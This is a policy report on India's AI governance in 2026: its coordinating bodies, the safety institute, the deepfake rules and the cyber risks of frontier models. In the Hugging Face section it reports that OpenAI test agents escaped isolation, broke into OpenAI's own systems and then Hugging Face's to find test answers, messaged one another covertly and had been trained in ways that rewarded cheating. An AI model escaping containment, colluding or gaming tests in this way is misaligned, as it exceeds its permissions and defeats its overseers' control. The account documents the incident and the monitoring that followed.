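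The group that coordinates India's AI policy does not include the sector regulators. Nadkarni, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, called this a notable gap that had raised questions about how comprehensive the arrangement was. The gap matters more in India than it would elsewhere because the whole approach depends on those regulators. The officials who supervise a bank's use of AI, for example, have no seat in the group. The home ministry, which the guidelines place among the agencies enforcing the law, and the foreign ministry, which handles AI diplomacy, have no seat either. The group can still consult all of them.

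The group has a wider job than the committee had planned, which is reflected in the word "Economic" in its name. According to Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*, the group will study how AI affects employment and draw up a ten-year plan for its use. It will sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", depending on whether the data, skills and laws are ready and whether workers can adjust. On safety, it will study new risks and gaps in the law, and issue guidelines that hold companies to existing Indian law. The tasks in the official statement do not include fining companies or taking products off the market.

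Sorting uses this way could become the most distinctive part of the Indian framework. The White House accord has no category for an AI system that works as intended but reaches a country before its laws and workers are ready. If the group put automated loan refusals under "defer", for example, that would affect more Indians than most safety tests, but the group would need the RBI to make banks comply.

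The group's main public record so far is its founding order and what officials have told reporters about their plans. Two weeks after the group was created, Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that senior officials expected it to push for a single legal framework covering every company that offers AI in India, including foreign ones. They also expected it to concentrate funding on a few uses in health, farming and education, with measurable results within 12 to 18 months.

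The other new body, the Technology and Policy Expert Committee, advises the group. The guidelines had described a small committee with experience in engineering, law, public administration and national security. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), an order dated 13 April, gives it six seats. MeitY's secretary chairs the committee, and Ravindran and Rajat Moona, the director of IIT Gandhinagar, each have a seat. The other three seats belong to industry bodies: Nasscom, the Data Security Council of India and the Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology.

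Half the committee's seats went to industry, and none is reserved for a lawyer, a security specialist or anyone who represents users. The secretary who chairs the committee also convenes the group it advises, which probably speeds up the work but makes the advice less independent.

This committee briefs the governance group on new AI capabilities, risks, legal gaps and developments abroad. The ministry says it turns technical and policy questions into "actionable insights", as quoted in News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). Any advice it has given is mostly not public. Nasscom had been entitled to a seat on the committee for almost six months when its chairman called for an Indian commitment in October.

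### The safety institute

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and failures and develops ways to measure them. Vaishnaw announced India's at the end of January 2025, along with the availability of more than 18,000 GPUs. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the IndiaAI Mission would "incubate" the institute as a hub, and universities, research bodies and companies would join it and take on projects.

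In May 2025 IndiaAI, which runs the mission, invited organisations to become partners. Each selected partner would set up an IndiaAI Safety Institute cell, and the hub would divide the work among the cells according to their expertise. Universities, start-ups, other companies, trusts and government agencies could each submit one proposal. Funding was subject to grant-in-aid terms. IndiaAI extended the deadline from 9 June to 9 July.

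A network suits a country whose AI researchers work in many cities and languages. A Tamil-speaking team in Chennai is better placed than an office in New Delhi to judge whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice in Tamil. But a cell inside a university depends on professors who also teach and publish, and they may not be free when a test of a new model has to begin within days. Without a strong hub to set priorities and keep methods consistent, the network could produce a series of separate research projects.

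The institute's mandate includes Indian safety tools, benchmarks and ways of measuring risk, as well as guidelines and training. The governance guidelines also asked it to test AI systems, draft standards, advise regulators and represent India in the international network of safety institutes. It has no power to demand a model from a developer or to punish anyone.

Official descriptions disagree about whether the institute has been established. The guidelines called it "recently established" in November 2025. In February 2026, PIB listed it among the new institutions that the guidelines recommended establishing. A month later, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already at work. On 1 October, Hindustan Times (2026) published a column headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*.

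A remark on 7 October by Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, helps explain the confusion. He said the mission had 13 projects under its Safe and Trusted AI pillar and that the number would grow once the institute was formally constituted (Business Standard, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*, 2026). So twenty months after the announcement, the institute was probably still a programme inside the mission, with a name and some funded research but no formal existence of its own.

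Shrivastava did not name the 13 projects in Business Standard's account. The guidelines give four subjects of the mission's safety research:

- **Machine unlearning** removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. A hospital might need it when a patient withdraws consent.
- **Bias mitigation** looks for and reduces unfair differences, such as a hiring tool that marks down applicants from one community.
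- **Privacy-enhancing tools** let developers use sensitive data while exposing less of it.
- **Explainable AI** shows which factors led to a result, so that a rejected borrower can find out why.

These subjects fit an application-led industry well, because an Indian company that adapts a model can use all four. But the government could not use any of them to determine how dangerous the next frontier model is. The projects had not closed the gap in testing either. On the same day, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced a single safety benchmark.

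Britain's AI Security Institute, founded as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, is an example of a well-funded safety institute. It grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of initial public money and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. In 2024 it tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. It relies on developers' consent for this access rather than on legal power over them.

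The Indian institute's call for partners gives neither a budget nor a staff size. The closest public figure is for the IndiaAI Mission, which received Rs 2,000 crore (about 230 million US dollars) for 2025-26, according to CeRAI's *Announcements on AI in the 2025-26 Union Budget*. That was nearly twelve times the previous year's revised figure, but it has to cover all of the mission's work. The guidelines recommend that the government give the institute "adequate resources" but don't suggest an amount.

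The guidelines direct the institute to evaluate AI systems but do not specify how it would get access to unreleased models. The institute can test any model on the market as an ordinary customer, which may be enough to start with for harms in Indian languages. Testing after release is much less useful for preventing cyberattacks, because attackers can use the model by then too.

### Why the government preferred guidelines

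The committee judged that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", mostly because existing statutes covered many of the harms. A person who uses a deepfake to impersonate someone can face charges under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code. The Consumer Protection Act covers false advertising about what an AI product can do, and laws on disability and caste discrimination can apply to an AI recruitment tool.

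The other reasons were practical. Indian regulators have limited capacity, and no single regulator is in charge of new technologies. Licences and mandatory approvals would burden companies while the industry was still young. Voluntary measures are quicker to change and can supply evidence for binding rules later. The committee also saw wide adoption of AI as a source of economic growth, so a rule that slowed adoption would hold back growth.

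The argument about existing law is strong for deliberate wrongdoing, since fraud committed with a cloned voice is still fraud. It is weaker when a product fails and several companies share the blame. The Information Technology Act dates from 2000, and the committee could not say clearly how the Act's categories apply to a system that generates its own text. If the lending assistant misleads a borrower, the lender, the start-up that built the assistant and the American developer can each blame another. The committee proposed "graded" liability, which would depend on what each company did, how risky it was and how much care the company took, but this still has to be written into law. The data protection act, which the committee also relied on, had passed in 2023 but still lacked its rules when the committee wrote.

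The government's own summary supports critics who say the guidelines lack enforcement. In it, PIB conceded that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and that users often have no accessible and effective way to complain. The committee recommended mandatory complaint systems that work in several languages. Such a system might be more useful to an ordinary user than an audit, but the recommendation does not oblige companies to build one.

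The weakness of gathering evidence first is that binding rules must wait for proof of harm, and much of that proof is to come from companies that report voluntarily. If few companies report, the industry could look safe only because the database is empty. A modest duty to report serious failures in lending or health care would have avoided this with little burden on companies. Indian companies already have to report cyber incidents within six hours, which shows that they can handle such a duty.

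The record on public participation is mixed. The committee existed partly to review submissions, and it received a respectable number, more than 2,500. But its membership was narrow. Eight of its eleven members had posts or fellowships with the government or its bodies, and none came from a consumer, labour or digital-rights organisation. The guidelines also cite one member's paper on making self-regulation work, and a document on techno-legal regulation from iSPIRT, a technology group that another member co-founded. Citing them is not improper, as these people know the subject well. But the expert committee that followed is no broader, although Rediff's version of the PTI report lists civil society and users among those who should help shape an Indian commitment.

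The government's assessment had begun to change by late 2026. Vaishnaw said on 8 October that a consultation paper, a step towards an AI law, would be out within a month. In December, MeitY attributed the paper's delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

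## Deepfakes and India's rules on AI-generated content

India already had binding rules on deepfakes, one of the dangers that PTI's speakers named, while the consultation paper for its general AI law was still pending. In February 2026, MeitY amended its rules for online platforms to cover deepfakes and gave companies ten days to comply. Unlike the White House accord, which applies to companies that train models, the amendment applies mainly to companies that host and spread videos.

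Victims of deepfakes need different kinds of help. If a fraudster clones a manager's voice to get a payment approved, the company needs its bank to stop the transfer. A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image needs every copy removed quickly. A deepfake of a candidate confessing, released two days before an election, mostly harms voters, who need to hear that it is false more than they need it deleted.

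### Why deepfake harm is hard to count

It is hard to establish how common each kind of deepfake is in India. Police bring deepfake cases under older offences such as impersonation, obscenity and defamation, so totals for those offences mix cloned voices with ordinary lies told over the phone. The totals also leave out victims who were too embarrassed to report.

Platforms can count the fakes they remove, but that number also rises when their software improves or their deadlines get shorter, so removals could have gone up after February 2026 even if nobody was making more deepfakes. Surveys reach people who never went to the police, but respondents can only report the fakes they noticed.

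The incident database proposed in India's governance guidelines could be more useful if each report recorded the deepfake's purpose, its language, the money lost and the hours before removal. Without these details, deepfake fraud may appear to have doubled only because twice as many people reported it.

### Two Indian cases

The best-known Indian deepfake case began in late 2023, when a clip showing the actor Rashmika Mandanna's face on another woman's body spread across social media. Delhi police arrested a suspect in January 2024, more than two months after the clip went viral. The arrest may deter others, but it came too late to limit the clip's spread.

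In August 2026 the Bombay High Court ordered X, Meta and Google to take down defamatory deepfakes about Nitin Gadkari, the road transport minister, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Bombay HC Directs X, Meta, Google To Take Down Defamatory AI Deepfakes* (2026). The dispute involved the government's policy of blending ethanol into petrol, and the petition referred to claims that the minister's son runs an agricultural company.

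People can legitimately criticise fuel policy and the business interests of ministers' families, though not with a fabricated video. A court can hear arguments about how to distinguish legitimate criticism from fabrication. But few private citizens could take three of the world's largest technology companies to a High Court, and a fake video keeps spreading while lawyers prepare the case.

DT Next's *Flagging governance risks* reports a similar complaint in a government white paper, in which the principal scientific adviser's office found that existing provisions on impersonation, obscenity and defamation usually apply only after the harm is done. The February amendment was partly an attempt to make companies act earlier.

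### What counts as synthetic

MeitY (2026) published the amendment on 10 February, and it took effect on 20 February. Its legal term, "synthetically generated information", means computer-generated or computer-altered audio, images or video that appears real and shows a person or event in a way viewers would probably find indistinguishable from the real thing. The definition covers a convincing clone of a minister's voice but not a cartoon of the minister.

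India's definition of AI-generated content excludes text, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates' summary of MeitY's published answers to questions. An AI-written press release with a fake quotation therefore needs no label, though the older rules on unlawful content still apply to it. An earlier White House executive order, quoted by the Mozilla Foundation, included text in its definition.

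The amendment exempts three kinds of work:

- routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction or noise reduction, that does not change the meaning
- good-faith preparation of documents, teaching materials and research, unless the result is a false document
- improvements to accessibility, clarity or translation that do not generate or alter any material part of the recording

The day after publication, the ministry stressed that AI-assisted educational material and harmless technical changes need no label, as ThePrint's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling* reported.

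The translation exemption matters more in India than in most countries. Bengali subtitles on a Hindi speech are clearly exempt. But if a party uses AI to dub the speech into Bengali in the speaker's own voice, the dub probably needs a label even if every word is accurate, because the software generates a new soundtrack. Requiring a label seems right, since the speaker never said those words in Bengali and a listener can't easily check the translation.

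### What companies must do

The rules apply to "intermediaries", companies that store or pass on other people's material. The new duties cover intermediaries whose services let people create or share synthetic content. Nishith Desai Associates points out that the October 2025 draft covered only services that let people create it, and that the final wording could reach messaging services and cloud storage.

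These companies must use reasonable technical measures to stop people from making or sharing unlawful synthetic content. SCC Online (2026), a legal publisher, lists the main categories:

- sexual abuse material involving children, intimate images without consent, and other obscene or privacy-invading material
- false documents and electronic records
- material about making or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition
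- false depictions of a real person or event that are likely to deceive

Other synthetic content is allowed with a label. A picture or video needs a prominent visible notice, and an audio clip needs a spoken one at the start. Where technically feasible, the company must also embed permanent metadata (information stored in the file) with a unique identifier that shows which company's tool made or changed the content. The company must not let users remove the label or the metadata.

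The labelling rule became more sensible between the draft and the final text. The draft required labels to cover at least 10 per cent of the content. Tattle (2025), an Indian civic-technology group, objected that the draft's broad definition of AI-generated content could also cover spell-checked text and music remixes, so most online content would need labels and checks. MeitY then narrowed the definition and dropped the 10 per cent requirement.

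Large social media platforms have further duties. The threshold is 50 lakh (five million) users in India, according to the exam-preparation site SuperKalam (2026). Before publishing a user's content, such a platform must ask the user whether it is synthetic, check the answer with suitable technical tools, and label the content if the user says it is synthetic or the check indicates that it is.

The amendment does not specify a language for the labels. Platforms must remind users of the rules every three months, in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the constitution. A small English label on a Marathi video would be of little use to a viewer who reads only Marathi. MeitY could fix this by requiring the label to match the language of the recording, or by choosing a symbol and teaching people what it means.

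### Deadlines and the loss of safe harbour

The amendment also shortened the deadlines for removing content and answering complaints. The new deadlines apply to all unlawful material, including material made without AI.

| What the platform receives | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or a reasoned government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint from the person shown, or someone acting for them, about nudity, sexual content or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
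| A request to remove certain other prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| A general complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

A government notice must be in writing and come from an authorised officer. If the police send it, the officer must be at least a deputy inspector general, a rank well above that of the head of a local police station.

A platform that fails in these duties risks losing "safe harbour", the protection under section 79 of the Information Technology Act that generally shields platforms from liability for users' content. Without that protection, the platform has to defend itself under whichever law the content broke. The victim of a defamatory video, for example, could pursue the platform as well as the person who made the video.

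A large platform fails in its duty if it "knowingly" allows or promotes synthetic content that breaks the rules, or knowingly fails to act on it. MeitY did not explain how much a platform has to know. Nishith Desai Associates notes that it is unclear whether a platform could lose its protection for honestly failing to detect a fake.

### A cloned voice, hour by hour

Suppose a fraudster clones the voice of a Telugu film star and makes a video of her recommending an investment app. If he uses an online voice-cloning service, the service must take reasonable measures to stop him, because the video falsely depicts a real person in a way that is likely to deceive. If he runs a downloaded model on his own laptop, no intermediary is involved yet.

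At 9 am on Monday he uploads the video to a large platform and answers no when asked whether it is synthetic. The platform's detection software was trained on little Telugu and doesn't flag the video, so it appears without a label. The platform may still have complied with the rules, since it only has to take reasonable and proportionate technical steps to check his answer.

The star's manager sees the video at 11 am and complains of impersonation. The platform has until 1 pm to remove it. If a fan, who cannot act for her, had reported the same fraud, the platform would probably have had 36 hours, until 11 pm on Tuesday. Thousands of people could lose money in that time.

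The platform might wrongly decide that the video is a genuine advertisement. If an authorised police officer then sends it a written notice with reasons at 2 pm, it has until 5 pm to remove the video. It can also suspend the fraudster's account, but it must preserve the evidence. The law may require it to disclose the fraudster's identity to the star or the police.

By then, other people have reposted the video. The amendment requires large platforms to use suitable tools to find exact copies of material they have removed, whereas the older rule only required them to try. But a copy with a new border or two seconds missing is no longer exact, so the manager may have to complain again. On an encrypted messaging service, the company cannot see the video unless someone reports it.

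Even if the platform meets the two-hour deadline, the video is online for four hours. These rules can shorten a fraud considerably, but preventing it would require detecting the video before publication, which is the least reliable part of the system.

### How well labels and detection work

Labels help most when the creator is honest. A school that makes an AI video of a historical figure will probably label it, so its pupils will know the video is AI-generated. A fraudster will choose a tool that adds no label, or remove the label afterwards. As viewers get used to labels, they may also trust an unlabelled fake more than before.

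NDTV explains that people can crop a visible mark out of an image or edit out a spoken notice, and presents permanent metadata as a deeper layer of protection. Metadata is harder for a casual user to remove, but it isn't truly permanent, because filming a screen with a second phone creates a new file with none of the original's metadata.

A watermark hidden in the picture or sound itself can survive some copying, but heavy editing may damage it, and reading it requires the right software. NIST, the American standards body, covered provenance records, watermarks and detection in its 2024 overview of synthetic content. A platform needs all three, because it can only rely on detection when a file has no metadata or watermark.

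Detection software misses some fakes and wrongly flags some genuine uploads, and both errors matter a great deal at the scale of a large platform. Suppose a platform receives a million uploads in a day, including 10,000 realistic fakes, and its software catches 90 per cent of the fakes but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine uploads. It would find 9,000 fakes, miss 1,000 and flag 49,500 genuine uploads, so about 85 per cent of its warnings would be wrong.

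These numbers are invented, and good software may do much better. But they show why a platform cannot simply delete everything its software flags, and why a high detection rate is not very informative without the rate of false alarms. Nishith Desai Associates expects cautious platforms to instead label so much content that users stop paying attention to the labels.

The government is supporting Indian detection projects. IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026) names two of them, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak. SuperKalam attributes Saakshya to the engineering institutes IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras. A tool that works on clean English speech could fail on a Telugu voice message, so to be useful to platforms and police, such projects should publish their error rates for each language, measured on the noisy, compressed clips that people forward.

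According to DT Next, the white paper from the principal scientific adviser's office found takedowns and moderation insufficient against fakes that people can quickly generate and copy. It called for enforceable ways to trace content and for coordinated incident reporting, but said that many of the technical tools were immature, lacked common standards and had no formal legal recognition.

### Free speech and over-removal

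Critics fear that the short deadlines will lead platforms to delete lawful speech. Singh (2026) warns in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* that platforms may rely on automated systems that take down parody, satire and political commentary, and that platforms and users have little chance to challenge an order before the content disappears. Muskan (2026) points out in *Regulating Algorithm* that software already makes many of these decisions because human staff cannot look at everything people upload.

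The amendment gives platforms more reason to remove material than to keep it. A platform that removes material to comply with the rules keeps its safe harbour, while one that leaves unlawful material online may lose it. If a platform has half an hour left to act on a notice about a satirical video, its lawyers will probably advise deletion. The satirist's complaint would then probably fall under the general seven-day deadline, by which time the video may no longer be topical or the election may be over.

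Kumar (2026), in *The Regulation of Synthetic Media in India*, argues that only large companies with automated systems can realistically meet the deadlines. Kumar also raises the privacy risks of embedding traceable information in files. Depending on its design, an identifier that exposes a blackmailer could also help someone trace an anonymous critic.

The government's main answer is that content must be removed quickly. Officials told Singh's newspaper, The Pioneer, that 36 hours was too long once content had gone viral. MeitY can also point to its exemptions, and to safeguards for removal orders that took effect in November 2025. According to Digital India, those safeguards were meant to make removals "transparent, proportionate and accountable".

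At the close of the February summit, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said three countries had told India they wanted a framework like its own, Lokmat Times reported. Their interest is a diplomatic success, but the rules had only just come into force, so it could not have been based on how well they worked.

The argument for speed is very strong for sexual images, because the harm grows with every viewer and wrongly removing such an image for a day usually does the public little harm. The argument is weaker for political videos, where a mistaken removal can keep voters from seeing real evidence of misconduct. The government could keep the two-hour deadline for sexual images and let platforms put a prominent warning on disputed political videos while an independent reviewer examines the notice. Government notices currently have the same three-hour deadline for both kinds of content.

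### Enforcement and the courts

Since February, the government has put more effort into sending companies notices and advice. IANS describes a portal called Sahyog that centralises removal notices. In May the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) issued a notification on who may send such notices on its behalf. In November the government asked streaming services and news sites to take more care in nine areas, including AI-generated content, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026). The government had sent similar directions to television channels less than two weeks earlier.

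This activity does not show how often platforms meet the deadlines or how many of their removals are mistaken. In an August statement reported in IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026), a minister presented the shorter deadlines as evidence of a stronger framework. The deadlines are stricter, but a better test would be the median time from a victim's complaint to removal, along with the share of removals that the platform later reversed.

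MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders* (2026), a draft published on 30 March, would require platforms to follow the ministry's written advisories, codes of practice and guidelines on these duties as a condition of safe harbour. Each document would have to state its legal basis and scope and be consistent with the existing law and rules.

This power could help fill practical gaps, such as the language of labels. It would also let officials add detailed duties without amending the rules each time, even though the ministry called the changes "clarificatory and procedural". In August an official said the ministry might bring this part into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

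In September 2025, before the deepfake amendment, the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to the Sahyog portal, and X said it would appeal. The labelling duty raises a different constitutional question. Kumar expects opponents to attack it as compelled speech, because the state is making people attach a statement to their own work, but thinks courts may uphold it as protection against deception. A short factual notice on a realistic fake seems easier to defend than a three-hour deadline for removing political comment.

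### What a developers' accord could add

Much of what the platform rules require happens after someone has made a fake, but developers can act earlier. They could refuse to clone a voice without proof of the speaker's consent, put a hidden watermark in everything their models generate, and give platforms the software to read it. They could also test these safeguards in Telugu, Bengali and other Indian languages before selling a voice model in India.

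Some of this is already compulsory for tools that count as intermediaries, but a company that only supplies the model to a toolmaker may fall outside the rules. A voluntary promise could cover that company sooner than a new law could. The White House accord's four layers allow such promises, and two of its signatories, Google and Meta, are well placed to make them because they both develop models and run large platforms.

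Vaishnaw seemed to want something similar in October, when he promised to address deepfakes in new regulation. He said "the industry has to take the primary responsibility" (The New Indian Express, *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus*, 2026).

An Indian accord on synthetic voices would also have obvious signatories. Gnani.ai and other Indian voice AI companies could agree on a consent check and a common watermark without waiting for American developers. If the fraudster had used one of their services, the platform could have recognised the film star's cloned voice by its watermark at 9 am, before publishing the video. But if he had used a downloaded model without a watermark, the platform would still have had to rely on its detection software.

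## Cyberattacks and India's access to the strongest models

Unlike a deepfake, which has to fool someone to do harm, an attack on a bank's software can hurt customers who never notice it. Protecting them means finding the software's flaws before an attacker does. In 2026 the most powerful tools for finding such flaws were frontier models made by American companies, and India's national response team had no access to the best-known one for most of the year.

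On 7 October, Sudeep Shrivastava of the IndiaAI Mission said there was a dire need for AI regulation and guardrails. Business Standard reported that he cited the release of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, and an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### Mythos

Most large programs contain mistakes that nobody has found, and some of these would let an outsider read or change data. Security teams and criminals look for the same mistakes, so a model that helps one group can help the other. According to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said that Mythos had found flaws in widely used software that had survived because people had never noticed them, thought them unimportant, or found them too expensive to fix.

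Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on sale. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic described the model's abilities in a 244-page document. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was worried the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year.

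The company gave the model to a group of organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix that software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June. That figure doesn't show how many of the flaws were fixed.

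Indians benefit from this work without access to Mythos, because Indian companies also use Amazon's servers and Cisco's equipment. But a fix protects an Indian hospital only after someone installs it there.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible.

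OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. It used weaker safeguards than its products have, to find out the most the models could do, and meant to keep them isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out and compromised parts of the company's own research systems and then Hugging Face's while looking for answers to the test. No person had directed them to do this. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release drove most of the activity.

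OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training that had rewarded some forms of cheating, and partly to models that rarely gave up on a task. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that should have been working separately found a way to leave one another messages, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. Some agents refused to join in.

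OpenAI also had a monitoring system that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on this test. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. An internal team had seen some of the warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand their significance.

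Afterwards, OpenAI restricted access to the research model, isolated its tests more strictly and paused some training. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools during training or testing. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour.

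Hugging Face's difficulties during the investigation are especially relevant to India. Its staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and first sent the material to commercial frontier models. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

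Even Hugging Face, a well-connected AI company, could not get help from the leading American models in an emergency. An Indian bank with a paid account could easily have the same problem. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work, but defenders need to join such a programme before they are attacked.

### India's incident figures and the official response

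CERT-In, the national response team, handled more than 29.44 lakh (2.944 million) cyber incidents in 2025, or about 8,000 a day, according to the Press Information Bureau's *CERT-In* (2026). The total is a poor measure of the new danger because it predates Mythos and does not separate trivial incidents from serious ones or show how many involved AI.

The UPI payment system is a better indication of what India has to lose. In December 2025 it handled over 21 billion transactions worth more than Rs 27 lakh crore, or about 300 billion US dollars. India already had some defences, including separate response teams for finance and power, and 231 approved security audit firms. About 1,570 organisations took part in CERT-In's exercises in 2025.

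The government reacted quickly to Mythos. Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Triggers Bank Security Alarm, FM Sitharaman Steps In* reported that finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman met bankers, the RBI and CERT-In in April, and that officials called the risks unprecedented but said systems remained secure. On 26 April, CERT-In warned that frontier models could find flaws and carry out multi-stage attacks with minimal human help, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026).

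The RBI sent commercial banks its own advisory the next day and extended it to other payment operators on 1 June, according to KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-Accelerated Cyber Threats and Related Safeguards* (2026). KPMG says its subjects include AI agents with privileged access and the risks of relying on outside AI suppliers. Later in June, the RBI told banks to have their boards approve an assessment of gaps in their AI preparedness and to submit a dated plan by the end of the month, according to Outlook Business' *RBI moves to shield banks from emerging AI threats*.

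The RBI's deputy governor, Swaminathan J, said the central bank was fully equipped to handle threats linked to Mythos, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI*. But banks were still listing their gaps that month.

The most detailed Indian guidance is CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, published on 25 May 2026. It suggests how quickly an organisation should fix or contain each kind of flaw.

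| Flaw | Suggested time |
|---|---|
| Attackers already use it, and it affects vital systems open to the internet | 12 hours, where feasible |
| Critical, and outsiders can reach it | 1 day |
| Attackers already use it, but it affects internal systems | 1 day, unless other protections are in place |
| Critical, on high-value internal systems | 3 days |
| High severity | 5 days |

CERT-In's suggested repair times are demanding. Suppose a payments company can safely repair 20 high-severity flaws a day, and an AI model finds 300 on Monday. The repairs would take 15 days, but CERT-In suggests five. A better model would find more flaws, so the company would need more engineers as well as access to the model.

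CERT-In also encouraged organisations to use AI to defend themselves, with human approval for critical actions, and to have a fallback for any outside AI service they depend on. Eighteen days later, Anthropic's customers had reason to think they might need such a fallback.

### What Indian firms already have to report

CERT-In's repair times are guidance, but its six-hour reporting rule is binding. Section 70B of the Information Technology Act gives CERT-In its legal powers. JSA (2026), an Indian law firm, explains that CERT-In can issue directions and require reports of unauthorised access, malware outbreaks and breaches of critical infrastructure.

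The April advisory has less legal force than the 2022 directions behind that rule. But Khaitan & Co's *Frontier AI Risk Defence* (2026) says CERT-In has previously asked companies to show they followed its advisories. Khaitan & Co is a law firm that earns money from compliance work, so it has some reason to present advice as close to law. Still, a company that ignored a high-severity warning would have trouble explaining itself after a breach.

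A bank that suffers an attack may have to report it to the RBI as well as CERT-In, and to notify business partners if its contracts require it. The data protection act will add another duty once its core obligations are in force. Khaitan & Co warns that the deadlines for all of these can fall at the same time, and that many companies' response plans still don't bring in lawyers until later.

More duties may follow in individual sectors. In late October the telecom regulator, TRAI, proposed that telecom companies report serious AI-related incidents to it and get board approval for an AI policy, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. Ministry sources supported stricter rules for critical sectors because a strict rule from MeitY would affect everyone.

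These duties fall mainly on the organisation that suffers the attack, which may know very little about it. OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly. An Indian hospital in the same position could report a break-in within six hours but could not name the developer whose model was responsible. India would therefore gain from a rule or promise that developers quickly notify anyone their models have harmed, in any country. The White House accord contains neither.

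### Who in India could use Mythos

Within ten days of Mythos's launch, the Indian payment companies One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs had asked Anthropic to let them use the model to test their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026).

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements. NDTV's *India joins select countries with access to Anthropics' Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) noted that India was one of the countries, but that Anthropic did not name the Indian organisations. MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026) reported officials as saying there were fewer than ten, from cybersecurity, telecoms, banking and finance. The big IT services companies were not among them,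 which is odd given how much software they maintain for clients in India and abroad.

Reports conflict on whether the government had access too. Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) reported on 6 June that government agencies and private firms had it. But Krishnan said on 3 July that India was still negotiating with the United States, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), and he repeated this ten days later. Probably a few companies got access in June and CERT-In did not, though some agencies may have gained access and lost it within weeks.

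While it waited, CERT-In set up a "war room", an isolated environment where its staff used other AI models to find and fix flaws. Reports differ on Krishnan's estimate of how well this worked. Prokerala reported that existing models could carry out 60 to 70 per cent of the testing, while *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* reported that they had 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities. Neither figure measures how exposed India was, because a model might complete two-thirds of the planned checks and still miss the most dangerous flaws.

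CERT-In gained access to Mythos by 3 November, almost seven months after the launch. Ministry sources told PTI that the agency would send the model material slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem," Free Press Journal reported. The caution makes sense because sending sensitive code to an outside company's model may reveal how the agency's systems work, and the resulting list of flaws would be very valuable to a thief.

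Banks had similar worries. Outlook Business reported that they were considering whether they could use frontier models and still meet India's data localisation requirements, which make companies keep certain data in the country. Permission to use Mythos would not be enough for banks if using it meant sending that data abroad.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Export controls let a government restrict the transfer of sensitive goods or technology to foreigners. In June 2026 the United States applied them to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then Anthropic's two most powerful models. According to Lawfare, the models were withdrawn from 12 June to 1 July.

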